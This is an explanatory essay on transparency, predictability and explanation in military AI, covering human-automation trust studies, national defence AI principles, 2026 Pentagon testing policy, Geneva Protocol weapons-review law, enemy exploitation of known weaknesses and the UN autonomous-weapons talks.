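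The US Army Research Laboratory has had better results with displays designed around an operator's job. Its researchers, led by Jessie Chen, divide what a machine can show into three levels: its goals and current actions, its reasoning, and the results it expects, with their uncertainties. These correspond roughly to observing, explaining and predicting. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a program recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each person completed eight missions at each level of display, and each higher level added to the ones below it. The program's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions.

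Operators performed better and trusted the program more as the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. The program's errors came from information it had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent or a new piece of intelligence. The operators had that information, so they could read the program's reasoning and see what was missing. The crew of the boat usually have no second source of information about the seabed, so they could not expect the same benefit.

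Giving operators more of a program's reasoning does not always help them. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied operators who guided a convoy with a program that suggested route changes. Operators accepted fewer bad suggestions when the program gave its reasons, but much of this benefit disappeared when it also gave details whose relevance to the choice was less clear.

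The largest body of evidence comes from a four-year programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its managers, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies, some 10,800 of them without a researcher to guide them. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations tended to be most useful when the AI was wrong. An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it makes the error easier to see. The list of weights in the experiment with the flats did not do that, which is why that experiment seems to contradict this finding.

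In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, one of the programme's teams, tested how well explanations help people form an accurate idea of how a system behaves. They showed 124 people an AI playing a simple strategy game. Some saw a heat map of what the AI was responding to, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected from each move, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. As in the minehunting tests, a heat map alone brought no clear benefit.

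### Trust and warranted trust

Many of these studies also measured trust, which *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to carry out its tasks. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so researchers can measure it with a questionnaire without examining the machine. It is warranted only if the machine is about as reliable as the person believes, in the conditions at hand, and the person has good grounds for that belief. The Patriot crews trusted their system a great deal, but they had learned that trust from a culture that played down the evidence against it.

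Konaev and colleagues call the match between trust and capability "calibration". A crew with too little trust might ignore the boat's flags, while a crew with too much might treat an empty screen as proof that the channel is safe. A crew that believes the network finds nine mines in ten is well calibrated over flat sand but badly calibrated over ripples. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military AI research programmes studied trust directly. Most tried to build it into the technology through features such as explainability and reliability.

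Operators can still misjudge how much to rely on a system despite a good interface and long training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study of people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems, concludes that interfaces contribute to this bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

Commanders often have to rely on other people's judgment that a system can be trusted. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen imagines a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI system that another country developed. The commander's experts confirm that it was thoroughly tested. But the tests may not have covered the present conditions, and there may be no time for an explanation that would settle the doubt. The commander is then mostly trusting the experts and their testing process, and that trust is warranted only if the experts know the limits of the tests and disclose them.

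In *Trust but Verify* (2018), the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. One is based on predictability, where a person relies on a tool because it has behaved consistently. The other, which they call interpersonal, is based on understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions behind another party's actions. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card on military AI ethics, summarises the paper. According to the card, Roff and Danks think predictability is enough for simple tools that follow set rules in well-defined surroundings, but that weapons that adapt to a changing battlefield require interpersonal trust, because their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

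A sergeant who knows that a soldier is cautious and protective of civilians can make a fair guess at what the soldier will do in a village unfamiliar to both of them. A record of the soldier's past patrols would be less help if none of them had involved a village. Roff and Danks argue that the ways armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons do not give operators this kind of understanding of a machine. They recommend more training in how the weapons make decisions, designs that people can understand, and continuous evaluation.

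It is less clear that operators can acquire such trust in a neural network. The sergeant's guess works partly because people have a lot in common, and a few observations of a soldier's character support many predictions. A network may have very little in common with its operator. Some models fail at questions most people find easy, which suggests that an operator's intuitions about a machine's "character" could be badly wrong, and operators who feel they understand the machine may check it less. Knowing from experiments that the boat's network mistakes ripples for background would be a better basis for trust than a sense of what the network is like. That knowledge is also a form of understanding, and it helps operators make predictions about seabeds that resemble ripples without attributing values to the boat.

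### When explanations increase over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Several experiments have found that explanations increase it, even though they should reduce it by giving people something to check. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Working with the assistant improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

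Language models, which produce explanations with every answer, have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers worded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

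An explanation that increases reliance across the board can still look good in a trial. Suppose a crew review 100 of the network's answers, each of which is either "mine" or "no mine". Without explanations they accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations they accept 95% and 60%. If the network is right about 80 of the 100, the crew's correct decisions rise from

0.85 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 78

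to

0.95 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 84

and the navy would probably adopt the explanations. In a strait full of difficult objects where the network is right about only 40, the same habits give 64 correct decisions without explanations and 62 with them. The explanations never helped the crew tell good answers from bad. They simply made the crew agree more often, which pays as long as the network is right more than half the time.

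Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI if they make its answer easier to check than to work out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer quick to spot. A sonar display that outlined the supposed echo and shadow might help in the same way, because a trained operator could see at once whether they had the shape of a mine. A heat map of scattered pixels would probably not allow such a quick check.

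Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions of this on 199 people, including one that made them decide first. People over-relied on the machine less than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A navy that chose displays by operators' preferences could therefore easily pick the wrong one. Because the remedy takes time, it could work for a crew that reviews sonar pictures over an afternoon, but is unlikely to work for a Patriot crew with ten seconds.

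A little knowledge of AI may also lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI or a person. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among soldiers, but it suggests that a one-day course could make a crew trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

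The navy could measure how much its crews rely on the network. The simulated mines that test the network during a search could also test the crew. The software would add some false flags on harmless rocks and record how many of the misses and false flags the crew accepted, with and without explanations. The navy would have to remove the simulated objects from the final chart and insert them rarely enough that the crew did not start treating every odd result as a test.

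## What armed forces require of their AI systems

A government's rules determine whether its navy has to run checks like these. Since 2020 the United States, NATO, Britain, Australia and France have all published principles, directives or advice on military AI. They all want systems that behave as expected and that people understand, but they explain much more clearly how to show that a system behaves as expected than how to show that people understand it.

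### The American principles and the weapons directive

The US Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, based on a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

"Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documents. The board had wanted technical experts to have this understanding, but the adopted version refers to "relevant personnel", which could include the minehunting boat's crew. The definition goes beyond ordinary traceability by including understanding, which belongs to explicability, but records are the only evidence it mentions.

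A "reliable" system must be predictable. It must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Being "governable" includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off. This requires some observability, because people must notice a fault before they can respond to it.

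The principles are short and general. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is more specific. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the boat unless the navy armed it.

Testers must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. These requirements are close to a complete claim of predictability, because they specify the conditions, the period and the behaviour, but they give no acceptable failure rate.

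After any later change, testers must check that the safety features still work and look for new operating states (modes such as searching or tracking). These checks suit a program with a written list of modes, but a retrained neural network could keep all its modes and still begin to mistake buses for tanks, so testers would also have to repeat the recognition trials.

For observability, the directive requires a display that gives operators transparent feedback on the weapon's status. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and how fully they must be able to do so depends on the harm a mistaken attack could do. An engineer could meet this requirement by explaining what kind of network the weapon uses and which pictures it was trained on. The wording doesn't clearly require an explanation of why the weapon fired at a particular bus.

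### NATO, Britain and Australia

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a principle called "explainability and traceability", which requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through verification and validation by NATO or its members. But a system can pass validation even if nobody can explain it, as drugs with unknown mechanisms have. A separate principle, reliability, contains the same requirement as the American principles for tests within well-defined use cases. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept its principles.

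Britain's Ministry of Defence published its AI principles in 2022 and turned them into a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. The "reliability" principle requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must keep reviewing those limits as systems learn or move to new settings. The "understanding" principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers include the means of achieving this.

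The 2022 policy acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs to the satisfaction of the people accountable for the system. An accountable officer could therefore accept good test results in place of an explanation. This position is defensible and close to London's view of medicine, but it is misleading to call it "understanding".

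Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) came from government scientists and their colleagues and is not official policy. It groups its questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It puts testing under trust, and explainability under traceability, which covers how people record an AI system's actions. It gives project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. These tools help a team notice that it has no explanation for a system's behaviour, but they don't help it judge whether an explanation is faithful.

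### What the French texts distinguish

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) rejects weapons that could change their own rules for attacking targets. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons, to which a commander assigns tasks within limits of time and space. The opinion comes from the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, so it does not bind the forces.

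The committee bases confidence in a weapon on its qualification, its certification and the assurance that it does only what its designers intended. It observes that the correlations in a learned system mostly mean nothing to humans, which makes the results hard to explain. Soldiers who supervise such a weapon need enough information to follow and understand the mission and to predict the state the system is trying to reach, so that they can take over. Johnson and colleagues wanted roughly the same for robot teams, but put less weight on understanding.

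In its opinion, the committee also asks designers to consider the "interpretability", "auditability" and "guarantee" of results. These terms are close to explicability, traceability and predictability, but the committee does not define them. It is more definite about evidence, and calls for the most extensive qualification of functions with a large impact and little human supervision. Validation must be both technical and operational, and must take place before the weapon enters service and throughout its life. Qualification should also make it possible to investigate incidents.

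An appendix lists questions for a legal review. An engineer can check the answers to some of them, such as whether the system keeps learning during a mission or what it does when communications fail. Another is what level of understanding the system must give people "to avoid any ambiguity". That is a good question to put to a supplier, but it provides no standard for judging the reply.

The committee returned to the subject in January 2025. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, it says that every system must have clearly defined use cases for which someone has tested, verified and approved it. The forces must review these checks as the system and its uses change. The committee then sets three criteria for dependability:

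- Compliance means that the results fit the system's purpose and specification, and that the specification fits the users' needs. This combines verification and validation.
- Transparency means giving designers, commanders and users facts that let them understand "how and why" the system produced a specific result.
- Robustness means that the system works reliably and precisely despite attacks, misuse, failures or data unlike its training data.

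Compliance and robustness both concern predictability. Transparency is defined almost exactly as explicability is. The definition applies to a single result rather than the system in general, which makes it more demanding than the American definition of "traceable". But as evidence, the committee asks for documentation of the system's purpose, methods and reasoning, its training and test data, who was responsible for what, and the likely consequences of use. A supplier could write all of this, except the reasoning behind the results, before the system had produced any results in service.

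DeMAIA, one of the committee's examples, is a system for the crews of Griffon armoured vehicles. It searches the pictures from six cameras and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. A crew could learn from its documents which vehicles appeared in the training pictures, but not why a rectangle had just appeared around an empty patch of forest.

The committee partly makes up for this through training. Commanders should learn enough that AI systems do not become black boxes "for them", and operators should learn to recognise when a function is degraded, compromised or insufficient. The committee also considers an officer's doubts legitimate when a result conflicts with their own reasoning, and asks the officer to check the result whenever possible.

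Neither opinion lists observability, predictability and explicability together under those names. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), by two members of the National Assembly, also treats the ideas separately, in its discussion of autonomy and black boxes.

On predictability, they report the view of Gérard de Boisboissel, of the Saint-Cyr military academy, that a commander can foresee exactly how an automatic system will behave. With a semi-autonomous system, in his view, the commander can foresee the final effect but not how the system will achieve it. They take their definition of explicability from Dominique Lambert, who describes it as the ability to reconstruct and understand the chain of reasoning that led to a decision. This definition also joins two properties, because reconstructing the chain requires records and understanding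 it requires an explanation.

Emmanuel Chiva, then director of France's Defence Innovation Agency, told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that it would remain impossible to explain the whole process in a network of billions of neurons, although someone could in theory write out the sequence of numbers. He was describing a system that is observable but not explicable, though he didn't use the word "observable". In response to this difficulty, France's defence procurement agency worked with companies on a guide to specifying AI systems. The guide identifies an acceptable level of risk for using AI in certain functions.

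### The texts compared

| Text | Observability | Predictability | Explicability | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Auditable methods and data sources | "Reliable", within defined uses | "Appropriate understanding", under "traceable" | Tests throughout service; documents |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Feedback on status for operators | Works as anticipated against an adapting enemy | Personnel can explain technologies and data sources | Realistic tests, with more after changes |
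| NATO (2021) | "Transparent" | "Reliability", within defined use cases | "Explainability and traceability" | Testing, verification and validation |
| Britain (2022 and 2024) | Audit of the system or its outputs | "Reliability" | "Understanding" | Regular review and testing; an audit that satisfies accountable people |
| Australia (2021) | Records of actions, under "traceability" | Testing, under "trust" | "Explainability", under "traceability" | Checklist, risk matrix, assurance plan |
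| French Ministry of the Armed Forces, 2021 | "Auditability"; tracking and communication | "Guarantee" of results | "Interpretability" | Technical and operational validation |
| French Ministry of the Armed Forces, 2025 | Documents on methods and data | "Compliance" and "robustness" | "Transparency" | Tests in defined use cases; documents |

### What an approving officer could not check

Suppose an officer has to approve the minehunting boat under rules like these. The case is realistic, since the French mine-warfare programme SLAM-F is meant to detect mines automatically in sonar images (de Ganay and Gouttefarde).

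Most of the texts require a defined use case, but they don't specify how narrow it must be. If the supplier writes "minehunting in coastal waters", the use case includes both flat sand and rippled sand, where the network misses far more mines. The supplier could test only on flat sand and truthfully report that it tested the system within the use case. The officer needs an operating envelope that specifies the ripple height, range and types of mine, and should refuse a use case that doesn't include one.

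Robustness against what the 2025 French opinion calls "unforeseen events" has a similar problem, because testers can try only the events they have thought of, such as damaged pictures or a broken radio link. The officer can check which disturbances they tried and whether the boat switches to a safe mode when its data look unfamiliar. The officer should treat any broader claim as unproven.

"Appropriate understanding" is the hardest requirement to check. The Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence do not specify who decides what is appropriate, and a signed training record shows only that someone attended a course. An officer could test a sonar crew's understanding of a neural network by showing them 100 stored sonar images and asking them to predict which ones the network will flag. If the crew did no better than people without the training, they would not understand the network in any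 useful sense.

A good result would still show only that the crew can predict the network's behaviour. To check the supplier's explanation of a miss, the officer could ask the supplier's engineers to predict how the scores will change when the same mines appear on other seabeds, then have someone else run the test. None of the texts clearly requires such a check, although it could take less than a day with stored pictures.

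### Testing policy in late 2026

Commercial language models fit these rules less well than the boat does, because their makers sell them for almost any task. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic arranged to supply Claude to them through Palantir, a data software company. The Pentagon signed contracts with four model makers in July 2025. That December, it launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini.

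Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It required the department to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. The strategy did not repeal the 2020 principles or the 2023 Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon a few weeks later cited that directive and its requirement for rigorous testing before deployment.

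Some of these rules are easier to change than others. By law, a major weapon programme can't go into full production until it has completed operational testing, and only Congress can change that. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days of changing it, but Congress doesn't have to approve the change. The 2020 principles are also policy, and depend on officials choosing to apply them. The testing law is the hardest to change, but it seldom applies to the systems that are spreading fastest, because a subscription to a language model would rarely count as a major weapon programme.

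The Pentagon also has fewer people overseeing tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. Congress has since ordered the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with a deadline of June 2027, well after many of the models entered use.

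Hegseth defends the faster pace in his strategy by arguing that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Another argument for it is that armed forces can learn from use. The US Air Force opened an experimental chatbot to its staff in 2024 partly to find out how they would use it, which no laboratory test could have shown. This approach seems reasonable for drafting routine letters that someone will read before sending.

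Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that governments and AI companies were replacing the established standards for safety-critical systems with weaker ones. The established standards tie evidence to a particular use and an acceptable rate of failure, whereas a model's general test scores are tied to neither.

The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the amount of testing needed. To show that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 summaries of intelligence reports, the Pentagon would, by the 3/n rule, have to get experts to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one person. A large team could finish within the month, but the result would cover only summaries of that kind of report, and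 the next model would need its own test.

The French approach of approving one use at a time could work for some of these tasks. One use listed in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' 2025 opinion is a system that searches a headquarters' data and writes thematic summaries. An officer could test it by comparing its summaries with ones that experienced staff had written from the same documents. But if the software is a general chatbot, a user can later paste in a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first. The approval would not cover that request, but the model will probably answer it unless someone has restricted the software.

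## Weapons law, secrecy and the enemy

National directives on military AI are mostly policy, which ministers can rewrite. The law of armed conflict rests on treaties and custom, so it is harder to change, and it applies whatever technology an attacker uses. States set out its main rules on attacks in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These rules require attackers to foresee a good deal about what a weapon will do, but they don't require anyone to explain how it works.

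### What an attacker has to foresee

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives. Article 51(4) of the Protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Article 57, on precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

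"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to the time before the attack. The usual legal test is based on what a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position could have foreseen, rather than on what happened.

Suppose an army buys a small drone that circles over a chosen area, looks for tanks with a camera and a neural network, and dives onto the first one it finds without asking anyone. In trials, the network mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If n civilian vehicles pass below, no real tank appears and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle is

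1 − 0.999ⁿ

With the same network, the risk of mistaken identity is about 0.5% for an hour's patrol over a desert track that five vehicles use, and about 33% for an hour over a road that 400 vehicles use. Cutting the road patrol to 15 minutes reduces the risk to about 10%. Lawyers may disagree about whether this risk belongs under proportionality or precautions, but the commander needs the figure in either case and can calculate it without knowing how the network recognises a tank.

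### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". William Boothby explains in an article for the Lieber Institute that a reviewer normally considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If those change, the state needs further legal advice. The intended circumstances roughly correspond to an operating envelope, so a reviewer could approve the drone for empty desert but not for busy roads.

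The reviewer therefore needs forecasts of what the weapon will hit in those circumstances, how often it will be wrong and how far its effects will spread. Boothby wants the tests behind these forecasts to use the same kinds, sources and quantities of data as real operations. He also wants testers to have a complete list of what could make the system go wrong, from hacking to misreading its task, and to test for each item. Nobody could be sure such a list was complete, so a reviewer has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

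The United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which discusses autonomous weapons, that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

### The case for predictability

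On this reading of the rules, predictability is the property an attacker most needs in a weapon before using it. An explanation of the weapon's behaviour is not enough. Engineers could explain that Germany's V-2 rocket missed its targets by kilometres in 1944 because nothing could correct its course after the engine cut out, but lawyers still cite it as a weapon too inaccurate to direct at a military objective in a city. Conversely, an army can direct a drone at tanks if the drone's neural network recognises them reliably in stated conditions, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

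Observability clearly matters during an attack, because someone can call off a drone only if they can see what it is about to hit. But the duty to call off an attack applies only once a reason to do so becomes apparent, and armed forces have long used missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The less an attacker can observe during the attack, the better they must predict beforehand what the weapon will do.

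The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that soldiers in the field have little use for explanations. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI, and their users only need to know when they work and when they don't. If an unsupervised weapon uses opaque AI, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would either be too long to use or leave out something important.

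If a person does supervise the weapon, they may have only seconds to read the explanation, and it may mislead them. Wood cites two heat maps for one photograph of a dog that look almost the same, although one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. He also worries that armies could treat explainability as a formality and let people with only general training use any system that comes with explanations.

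Wood compares an opaque weapon to an assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can tell apart six ways his own dog sniffs, including one for food that might be nearby and one for food that is certainly nearby. He could describe the second as faster and more frantic, but a stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. He therefore wants each AI weapon, or small group of linked weapons, to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it.

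The comparison with dogs is useful but has limits. Unlike a dog, a network can change overnight if its supplier replaces its weights. A handler's experience also comes from situations like those in training, where test results are already a good guide. On the other hand, a handler who knows one copy of a network knows something about every identical copy, which is not true of dogs. This would help an army that wanted thousands of drones and could not spare a handler for each.

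Wood still thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures. Weapons reviewers also work before the system is used, and they rely on what those engineers can tell them, so his argument is more compatible with using explanations in a review than during operation.

Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies human-machine teaming at the Dutch research organisation TNO, gave evidence in 2023 to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. In his view, armed forces should not use AI that is very unpredictable to the human. Like Wood, he judges predictability relative to the person who has to rely on the system, so a drone could meet this standard with a trained handler but not with a new recruit. But a weapons reviewer can't tell from "very" what error rate to refuse, and an acceptable rate over the desert might be far too high over a busy road.

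### Can an unexplained process discriminate?

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby puts the opposing case mostly as questions. He asks whether a process can count as discriminating under Article 51(4) if nobody can explain its outcome. For proportionality, however, he asks about a process whose outcome nobody can *predict*. That question is easier to answer, because a commander can't weigh harm that nobody can foresee, whereas the answer to the first depends on how much successful tests prove.

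Suppose every tank in the drone's trials stood at the end of fresh tracks in mud, and none of the civilian vehicles did. The network might be responding to the tracks. Its error rate of one in 1,000 would be correct for the test range, but the drone might attack a tractor in a ploughed field. A reviewer would rule out farmland if they knew what the network responded to, but from the test results alone they might think it was as safe as any other open ground.

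The law requires foresight, and when a weapon is used outside the conditions of its trials, foresight may depend on knowing why the weapon got its answers right. This is the strongest reason for a lawyer to care about explanations before an attack. That doesn't mean the law requires an explanation of every weapon, since test results may be enough for a drone that flies only over desert like that in its trials.

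Boothby adds that several linked AI systems may be impossible to explain together even if someone can explain each one. He also considers what would follow if the law did require explanations. Some weapons already search for and identify targets by themselves, so certain interpretations of the law would prohibit weapons that armies have or soon will have. He expects a state fighting for survival to pursue such weapons anyway. This forecast may well be right, but it doesn't settle what the law allows.

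Boothby thinks states are likely to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would set a threshold for each use of AI according to what could go wrong, and testers would measure systems against it. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten. But nobody has such a scale. The drone is fairly safe over the desert and dangerous over the road, and a single number for its trustworthiness would leave out that difference, which is what the commander most needs to know.

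### After an attack

Suppose the drone hits a bus. The network may have mistaken it for a tank, the commander may have entered the wrong area, the supplier may have changed the weights since the review, or the enemy may have tampered with the signal. Investigators can confirm or rule out most of these causes from records of the camera images, the commander's settings and the software version. They need an explanation of how the network works only if it mistook the bus for a tank.

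The investigators' findings affect who is responsible. Boothby writes that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the review. A commander who kept to those limits would therefore have a good defence, but one who sent the drone over the busy road, knowing that the review had excluded it, would not. To tell these cases apart, a court needs to know what forecast the commander had and what they ordered. It can learn this from records without understanding the network.

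If everyone followed the rules and the network still hit the bus, there may be no individual to blame. The Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so the victims' families may have a claim against the state even then. But Boothby warns that people may be unable to allocate responsibility promptly if they can't find out what went wrong.

The army also needs an explanation before the next attack, when the commander has to decide whether to send another drone. It now knows of a bus that its trials didn't prepare it for. If nobody can say what was unusual about that bus, the error rate from those trials is harder to rely on. Investigators who find the cause can restore confidence in the forecast or show that it was never reliable.

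An explicable system can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Wood gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook for an Iranian fighter and shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Everything about the ship's combat system could be explained. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, the system and other units, including a bad interface and too much confidence in the equipment.

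### The enemy as an audience

Making an AI system easier to observe and predict does little harm in most uses, but in war it may help an enemy defeat the system. The 2023 article in *AI and Ethics* that equates visible parameters with explainability also argues that unpredictability has military value, because deception is part of war and an enemy who can predict a weapon can exploit it.

The minehunting boat shows how much an enemy could gain. Suppose again that its network finds 95% of mines on flat sand and 60% on ripples, this time in a strait where 90% of the seabed is flat. If the enemy scatters 20 mines at random, the navy can expect to miss

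20 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 1.7

If the enemy knows about the ripples and lays all 20 mines there, the navy can expect to miss 8 of them (20 × 0.4). The navy's forecast is now badly wrong, even though the network hasn't changed, because the enemy chose the conditions. A navy that suspected this could send divers to the ripples, so it also benefits from knowing its own weakness. But it has to find the weakness first and keep it secret from the enemy.

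Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, also told the Lords committee that summarising a black box can help an adversary. The more useful an explanation is to the crew, the more useful it is likely to be to the enemy. An enemy who captured the boat's weights would still need computers, simulated sonar pictures and some time to find the network's blind spots, but one who overheard that it misses mines among regular stripes could use the information immediately.

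This is a reason to keep some explanations secret, but not to do without them. The enemy can still discover a fault that nobody on the navy's side understands, perhaps by laying different mines and watching which ones the boat finds. Secrecy also keeps out allies and independent experts who might have noticed the fault.

Exploiting a weapon's weaknesses is often lawful. Article 37 of the Protocol lists camouflage and decoys among permitted ruses, so an enemy who knew what the tank-hunting drone responds to could lawfully build cheap decoys to attract it. The enemy might also learn that the drone ignores anything shaped like a bus, and disguise its tanks as buses. The army would then be tempted to make the drone less cautious about buses, which would put civilians on real ones in more danger. A legal review from before the enemy learned this would no longer describe the conditions in which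 the drone is used.

### Predictable to one side only

A system can be predictable to its commander but not to the enemy if the commander knows something the enemy doesn't. Suppose the minehunting boat has eight lanes to search, and a program chooses one of the 40,320 possible orders using a secret number that changes every day. A commander who has the number can run the same program ashore and learn the order in advance. An enemy who captured the program last month but doesn't have today's number has a one in eight chance of guessing the first lane. The commander's advantage shrinks during the day, because only two orders remain possible once the enemy has watched the boat search six lanes.

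The same method is much harder to apply to recognition, because the network has to recognise the same mines every day, whereas the navy can change the boat's route every morning. The navy could train several networks and choose one at random for each search, so the enemy would not know which blind spots to exploit. But each network would need its own trials, and their blind spots might overlap, as the language models' did on the easy questions.

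The commander and the enemy usually need to predict different things. Before sending the drone, the commander has to know that it will stay within a certain area, attack only what looks like a tank, strike at most once and stop after a set time. An enemy tank crew trying to avoid it has to know which area and when. The commander can satisfy the law without being able to predict the exact minute of an attack, and without telling the enemy any of this. The argument from deception therefore supports making weapons unpredictable to the enemy, but not to the side that uses them.

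Repeated use gradually reduces the advantage. Every strike gives the enemy another example of what the drone attacks, and they may recover the model's weights from any drone that crashes without exploding.

Some people on the other side should be able to predict how the weapon will behave. Soldiers who want to surrender need to know how to signal this to a machine, because the law forbids attacking them once they have clearly signalled surrender. Civilians need to know what to stay away from, and Article 57 requires advance warning of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. A 1907 treaty on sea mines contains a similar compromise. A state whose mines are no longer under surveillance must notify shipping of the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs permit.

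### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. A group of government experts (GGE) spent the last three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Its suggested limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks are much the same as those that made the drone's effects predictable over the desert. It also calls for states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in use.

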